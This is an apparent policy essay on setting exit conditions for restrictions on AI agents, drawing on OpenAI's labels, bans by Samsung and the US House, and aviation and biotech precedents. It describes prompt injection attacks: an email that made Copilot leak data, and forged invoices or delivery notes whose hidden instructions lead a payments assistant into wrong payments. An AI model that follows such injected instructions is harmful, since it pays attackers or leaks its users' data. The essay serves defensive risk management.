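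In February 2026, OpenAI began marking this and a few other existing features with an "Elevated Risk" label. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said "we will remove" a label once the company determined that security advances had sufficiently mitigated the risks for general use. By June, OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* said "may remove" instead, and the risks had to be "reasonably" mitigated. OpenAI gives no test for "sufficiently" or "reasonably", and "may" does not oblige it to remove a label even if it decides that the condition has been met.

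OpenAI has not announced the removal of any label, and the latest entries in its *Release notes*, from October, do not mention one. Its documentation still labelled Codex's network access in June 2026, and OpenAI still used that feature as the example on the help page in September. But the help page does not list every labelled feature, so a label could disappear from a settings screen without outsiders noticing.

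The labels also have a legal effect, because OpenAI's standard warranties cover its generally available services but not labelled features. Keeping a label limits OpenAI's liability, so it has a reason not to remove one even though removal would make the feature more attractive. Removing a label would therefore be more informative than an ordinary safety claim, because OpenAI would then be offering the feature on its normal terms. Customers still would not learn from the removal what attack success rate OpenAI had accepted.

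Lockdown Mode, announced the same day as the labels, is a restriction users choose for themselves. It disables agent mode and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so an injected instruction cannot send data out through a live web request. Ordinary software enforces these limits. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and said most users did not need it, then extended it to personal accounts in June 2026.

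OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has no exit condition, and hardly needs one when its user can end it at any time. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, personal users can turn it off for a single chat from a menu. In managed workspaces, an administrator assigns the mode, so a member needs someone else to lift it. The mode does not limit Codex's network access, the feature OpenAI uses to illustrate its warning label.

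OpenAI also dropped a reassurance about prompt injection from its FAQ. In an earlier version quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI had written that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By December 2026, its answer to the same question called prompt injection a known security risk.

### Samsung's temporary ban

According to Techzine, Samsung Electronics first barred employees from using ChatGPT at work, then allowed it in early 2023. Soon afterwards, employees gave the chatbot sensitive company data on several occasions. In May 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. It also cited a survey in which 65% of employees agreed that such tools created security risks. Samsung took three years to loosen the restriction again.

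Samsung described the new ban as temporary. International Business Times UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns* reports that it was to last while the company worked to "create a secure environment" for the tools. The aim was reasonable, but employees could not tell from it how long the ban would last or what would count as secure.

On 12 June 2026, Samsung's Device Experience division, which makes consumer products, began using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the semiconductor division, which already had Claude, got ChatGPT the same day. Samsung's ban had therefore ended earlier for Claude in the semiconductor division, although the company presented June as the turning point in its announcement.

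The published reasons for the change were mostly about usefulness. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung wanted to speed up its adoption of AI by no longer relying solely on its own models. In April and May, 2,500 employees had tried the three services and stated their preferences. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* describes this as an assessment of usability and effectiveness in daily work. A usability trial would not show whether the environment had become secure, though Samsung may also have reviewed security privately.

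The public security argument for the deployment came from OpenAI, which sells Samsung the products and buys memory chips from it. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) cites the business version's data protection, access management and security controls. These address the problem of 2023, when employees pasted secrets into a consumer chatbot. They are less relevant to prompt injection, which became a bigger concern with the arrival of agents such as Codex. Samsung's deployment includes Codex, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Samsung lets it use the internet.

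### Copilot in the US House of Representatives

The House ban came closer to having an exit condition. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that in March 2024 Catherine Szpindor, the House's Chief Administrative Officer, banned staff from using Microsoft Copilot. Her office removed the commercial version from House computers because it might leak data to cloud services that the House had not authorised.

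Five days later, Szpindor told staff that her office would review a version that Microsoft was building for governments, with stricter security and compliance standards. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) presented this as a way for Copilot to return. Unlike waiting for practices to "mature", a review can be finished, even though it has no pass mark. This review also concerned one named product and one named danger.

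In September 2025, about eighteen months after the ban, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that 6,000 House staff would get access to Copilot that autumn. FedScoop quotes him crediting the Chief Administrative Officer and a House committee. Telecom Live's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI arrives in the US House of Representatives* describes the rollout as a one-year pilot, which gives the House a natural point to reconsider.

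The House banned Copilot because of where it sent data, which reviewers can check in contracts and system settings. Those checks would not find a flaw like EchoLeak, which let an email containing injected instructions make Copilot leak internal data. Moving Copilot to an approved cloud would remove the danger the House identified but might not prevent this kind of attack.

### How long restrictions last without an exit condition

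A restriction with no exit condition or review date usually lasts until someone with enough authority reopens the question. They may do so for reasons unrelated to security evidence, such as a competitor adopting the tool or a new manager arriving.

This can make a restriction end too early as well as too late. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month (an invented figure) that someone at the company with the accounts-payable assistant lifts the ban on payments, and that good evidence that payments are safe arrives after two years. By then, there is a 52% chance (1 − 0.97^24) that the company has already lifted the ban without that evidence. If the ban is still in place, it will last another 33 months on average. If the company instead reviewed the evidence once a year, and lifted the ban only when the evidence was good enough, it would wait at most twelve months after the evidence arrived.

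This exaggerates the problem, because real companies respond to evidence to some extent. The cases include restrictions that lasted too long, ended without evidence, or ended because the seller chose to end them, though some cases are ambiguous.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Published grounds for loosening | Who decided | Tightened again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of actions in Claude in Chrome | About a year as the default | Attack success rates | Anthropic | None reported |
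| Block on financial sites in Claude in Chrome | At most 15 months | None in the safety guide | Anthropic | None reported |
| Label on Codex's network access | Since February 2026 | Not loosened | OpenAI | Not applicable |
| Samsung's first ban on ChatGPT | Ended in early 2023 | Unknown | Samsung | Yes, after leaks |
| Samsung's second ban | About three years in the consumer division | Usefulness and employee preferences | Samsung | None reported |
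| House ban on Copilot | About 18 months | Planned review of a government version | House officials | None reported |

Samsung's second ban is the best candidate for a restriction that outlasted its reasons. By spring 2024, The Decoder was reporting that many companies blocked consumer chatbots but used business versions, whose vendors guaranteed not to train future models on customer data. Samsung's consumer division waited another two years. But the company had its own models, so it lost less by waiting than others would have, and it may have had unpublished reasons for caution, so the case does not show that Samsung waited too long.

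Restrictions lifted without published evidence are easier to find. Anthropic widened access to its extension twice without publishing a new attack success rate, and stopped blocking financial sites without explaining why in its guide. Samsung's first reversal is the only one with a known bad outcome. Employees uploaded source code, and the renewed ban could prevent further leaks but could not retrieve that code.

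The extension is also a clear case of a seller ending its own restrictions. Anthropic chose and ran the test, judged the result, and had a commercial interest in a wider release. Yet it published much more evidence than Samsung or the House did, including the 16.7% result that made its earlier safeguards look weak. An independent tester could remove the conflict of interest, but only if the seller gave it the same access to the product. Customers cannot easily run such tests themselves, although they bear most of the losses if the seller is wrong.

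Restrictions can end quickly when the conditions for lifting them are stated. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT and told OpenAI to provide more disclosure and better privacy tools. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's Italy ban reversed after privacy concerns addressed* reports that the regulator lifted the ban after OpenAI complied, which happened by the time ChatGPT was about five months old. The ban may have ended quickly partly because the regulator could simply check whether a notice or a privacy setting existed, and not only because it had stated its demands. There is no such simple check for prompt injection.

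These cases are too few and too varied to estimate how long restrictions usually last. The bans by Samsung, the House and Italy were about privacy and data leaks, and only the two vendors' restrictions were mainly about prompt injection. The sample also favours restrictions that ended, because reporters cover a large organisation's decision to allow a tool but seldom report that another still forbids it. Small firms that lift a ban, or whose employees stop obeying it, are unlikely to appear in the sample.

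The vendors and organisations have also published very little about what happened after they loosened restrictions. Anthropic adds attacks it finds through real-world monitoring to its training library, so it has some record of attempts against its users. It does not say in its August 2026 announcement how many there were or whether any succeeded.

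## How aviation and genetic engineering set conditions for easing restrictions

Officials in aviation and genetic engineering have eased strict safety rules while the danger still existed. The aviation regulator limited how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport, and published figures that an aircraft had to meet before it could fly farther. Officials eased the containment rules for recombinant DNA as experiments and experience accumulated, relying on expert judgement.

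### Twin-engine airliners

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other can keep the plane in the air, but the crew has to land before that one fails too. The farther the plane is from an airport, the longer it depends on a single engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls flights beyond a set distance from an airport extended operations (ETOPS). The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limits back to 1936, when operators had to show that there was a landing field at least every 100 miles. A 1953 rule kept planes with two or three engines within 60 minutes of an airport at the speed they can fly with one engine out. Three-engine planes became exempt in 1964.

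The rule allowed the FAA to authorise longer routes. In *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the agency said it had given this little thought until recently, because most twin-engine airplanes lacked the range and payload to need authorisation. The twins of the 1980s could cross oceans, and airlines pressed for permission.

| Year | Permitted distance from an airport, in minutes on one engine | Main conditions |
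|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 | None |
| 1977 | 75, in the Caribbean | A safety evaluation of the area, the aircraft and the airline |
| 1985 | 120 | 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, a year's experience for the airline, and an acceptable shutdown rate (about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours in the 1988 guidance) |
| 1988 | 180 | At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of flying at 120 minutes |
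| 2000 | 207, in the North Pacific | Only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 | At most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and further design requirements |

Most of these steps come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The last shutdown rate comes from the design rules in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The rates in those rules still applied in September 2026.

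The FAA's aim in 1985 was to make twins as safe as the three- and four-engine planes already flying the same routes. It set a target for the chance of losing both engines through independent causes: at most one in 100 million per hour. Nobody could show that by waiting, since the 3/n rule would require 300 million hours without a double failure. But single failures are common enough to count. If each engine fails at a rate of r per hour, and the plane is t hours from an airport, the chance per hour of losing one engine and then the other is roughly:

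2r × rt = 2r²t

At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and two hours from an airport, this gives a risk of exactly one in 100 million. At 0.02 and three hours, the risk is about a quarter of that. The FAA's own method was more elaborate, but this simpler one shows why better engines increased the permitted distance so quickly, because the rate is squared and halving it lets a plane fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) describes a later model that also squares the rate. An industry and government working group found that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, independent engine failures were no longer a good enough reason to limit the distance.

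The service record alone is weaker evidence than it looks. An engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the limit for 180-minute approval would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Observing five would rule out only rates above about 0.042 per 1,000 hours, twice the limit. The FAA therefore also had specialists examine the causes of shutdowns and check that manufacturers had corrected them. In 1985 it wrote that no single parameter was enough to establish reliability.

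The design requirements covered dangers other than engine failure. A twin needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression has to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. The approach, which the FAA calls "preclude and protect," is to prevent diversions and make sure the plane survives those that still happen. The aircraft and the airline need separate approvals. Under the 1985 guidance, an airline also had to show its competence on a flight with FAA observers, including a loss of thrust on one engine, unless they had already seen that done in a simulator.

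Boeing later avoided the need for a service record. The FAA (2003) explains that special conditions in 1994 allowed the new Boeing 777 to qualify for 180 minutes as soon as it was certified. Today's design rules include a similar route. The manufacturer must correct relevant problems from its earlier aircraft, run the engine through a long test, take it apart for inspection, and fly simulated diversions of the maximum length.

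A manufacturer that uses this route has to report problems more closely once the plane is in service. A training sheet from ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, quotes the rule. For a twin-engine plane, the extra reporting lasts for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours and ends once the 12-month shutdown rate is at or below the required level and the FAA finds it stable.

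### Taking the permission back

In April 2018, the FAA also used its power to reduce the permitted distance, restricting Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), Rolls-Royce had found that, at high thrust and under certain conditions, the airflow made some compressor blades vibrate, which could crack them. When one engine fails, the crew runs the other at high thrust, possibly for hours. One engine's failure therefore made the other's more likely, so multiplying their failure rates understated the risk of losing both.

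AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the FAA cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140. The order took effect on the day of publication, without the usual comment period, and airlines had three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA (2018) estimated that the problem affected 262 aircraft and 21 airlines worldwide. It called the order an interim measure until Rolls-Royce had a fix, but in January 2019 the FAA (2019) also limited 787-8s with other versions of the engine.

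The FAA's stated reasons were several engine failures, cracked blades found during inspections, and the newly discovered vibration. It did not mention the fleet's shutdown rate. A company that withdrew its assistant's payment permission only when losses passed a threshold would miss this kind of warning. The company should also act when someone discovers a new way for an attack to succeed, even if no criminal has used it.

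### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s, they mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. They also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next, which gave the pause a natural point for review.

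About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended that most of the research resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments be postponed. They also agreed that precautions should be strictest at the start and be revised as methods improved and risk estimates changed. They did not specify what results would justify relaxing the precautions.

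In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At one level of biological containment, researchers had to show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the foreign DNA under specified conditions outside their normal culture. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes for powerful toxins.

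Much of the evidence for relaxing the guidelines concerned K-12. When volunteers swallowed it, it did not colonize their guts. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and reviewed such studies, along with failed attempts to make K-12 harmful by adding genes from dangerous strains. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. That year, biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria were less likely to make working animal proteins by accident.

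NIH researchers also tried to cause the harm that people feared. They inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. The result was reassuring about viral DNA in K-12, but the researchers tested only one virus.

NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978, a few months before the mouse results appeared in print. In 1980 it moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest level of physical containment, and by 1982 it had exempted most of them and dropped the outright bans. By then, laboratories had done thousands of experiments without a known case of illness caused by recombinant DNA. The decisions look sound in hindsight, but NIH had not set a test in advance, so a critic could not have shown that a relaxation came too early.

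| | Twin-engine airliners | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Survival and harmfulness of the bacteria, with no single figure |
| Required record | 250,000 engine-hours, or a programme of design and tests for a new aircraft | None fixed in advance |
| Who decided | The FAA, when manufacturers and airlines applied | The NIH director, with an advisory committee |
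| Route back to restriction | Monitoring of the world fleet, and orders that can take effect the same day | A new revision of the guidelines, with loss of funding for breaking them |

NIH was also a less independent judge than the FAA, because it funded the research it was restricting. In 1978, the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more members from outside the field to NIH's advisory committee.

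### How far the comparison holds

Engine blades crack for physical reasons that do not change when the FAA publishes a limit, so past flight hours are a good guide to how blades will perform in future. Attackers adapt, so accumulated service, the FAA's main evidence, is the part of its approach that applies least well to prompt injection.

Multiplying failure rates is also riskier for the payables assistant. Suppose 1% of injected invoices get it to draft a wrong payment, and a clerk misses 5% of wrong drafts. If the two failures were independent, only one injected invoice in 2,000 would succeed. But while the Trent engines lost their independence by accident, an attacker can deliberately write an invoice that misleads both the assistant and the clerk, so the success rate could be close to 1%. A second barrier is therefore worth more if the attacker's text cannot influence it.

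Service records also take too long to build up. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying 12 hours a day would need about seven months to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, and a vendor may replace its language model in that time. The Boeing 777 is a better precedent because the FAA accepted a demanding test programme in place of a service record, then required closer reporting. Tests of the assistant, however, would have to include attackers who adapt.

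Recombinant DNA is a closer parallel than aviation in one respect. Biologists had no accident record to learn from, so they deliberately tried to produce the harm, much as red-teamers do. Their results were reassuring, but adaptive attacks have broken most of the defences they were tested on, so an agency cannot ease its advice on agents on the ground that the danger was exaggerated. Containment is the more useful precedent. Biologists used weakened bacteria that were meant to die outside the laboratory whatever DNA they carried. Similarly, payment software can refuse an account whatever the model outputs.

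Neither set of rules had to deal with attackers. The engine rules covered mechanical failures and human error, and the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off its agenda. Both are good models for how to write a condition for lifting restrictions, including who decides and how permission can be withdrawn, but they are poor guides to how much testing is enough.

### A worked illustration

The six agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The example below shows how that "until" clause could be written as an exit condition for the accounts-payable assistant. The condition and its figures are invented for illustration, and no agency has proposed them.

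The company's assistant should only draft payments until the company has met every condition below. After that, the assistant may pay small invoices without approval until the permission expires or a withdrawal trigger occurs.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Permission | Send payments of up to €500 without approval. Larger payments, changes to supplier records and emails to outsiders stay restricted. |
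| Architecture | The payment software refuses any account that staff have not confirmed by telephone and any amount that does not match an open order. The assistant cannot change the accounts, the orders or the software. An outside engineer reads the code and sends forbidden payments straight to the software, which must refuse them all. |
| Adaptive test | Attackers get 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, against a copy of the whole product. They include experienced people and the strongest attacking model available, know the design, and may practise first. No payment may break the architectural rules, and at most 10 scenarios may end in a payment for goods that never arrived. |
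| Loss cap | The software pays at most €500 per supplier and €5,000 in total each month. |
| Judge | The company's auditor chooses a testing firm and pays it the same fee whatever the result. The firm fixes the scenarios in advance, decides whether the product has passed, and publishes every result. |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or as soon as the model, prompt, tools or payment software changes. |
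| Withdrawal | The assistant goes back to drafting the same day if a payment breaks the architectural rules, if anyone finds a way for it to change the accounts or orders, or if it pays for missing goods twice in six months. It regains the permission only after the company has fixed the cause and the firm has repeated the test. |

In this version, the company keeps the agencies' assumption that the model may follow an attacker's instructions. It grants the permission because the payment software limits what those instructions can achieve.

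The adaptive test has two pass marks because it checks for two different kinds of failure. Even one payment to an unconfirmed account fails the test, because it would mean the architecture has a hole. But 100 clean scenarios are too few to show there is no hole, so the code review has to provide most of the assurance.

Payments for missing goods are harder to rule out, because the assistant judges from delivery notes whether an order has arrived, and a dishonest supplier can forge a note or hide instructions in it. If such attacks worked in 10 of the 100 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be about 16%. With ten attempts a year and €500 lost each time one succeeded, the company would expect to lose at most about €800 a year. Ten attempts is a guess, and there could be more, but the monthly cap would limit losses to €5,000 before staff compared the assistant's payments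 with the warehouse records at the end of the month.

The expiry rule would be disruptive if the vendor changed its model every few weeks. The vendor could avoid most of the disruption by keeping the old model running until the new one had passed the adaptive test. The code review would remain valid, provided the payment software and the assistant's access had not changed.

Small firms might be able to afford this procedure if it were divided the way the FAA separates aircraft approval from airline approval. The vendor would have a standard version of the product tested once for all its customers. Each company would then only have to show that it had installed that version unchanged, that staff confirmed accounts by telephone, and that the software refused a few forbidden payments. A company that added its own tools would have to pay for a new test, which would discourage it from adding them.
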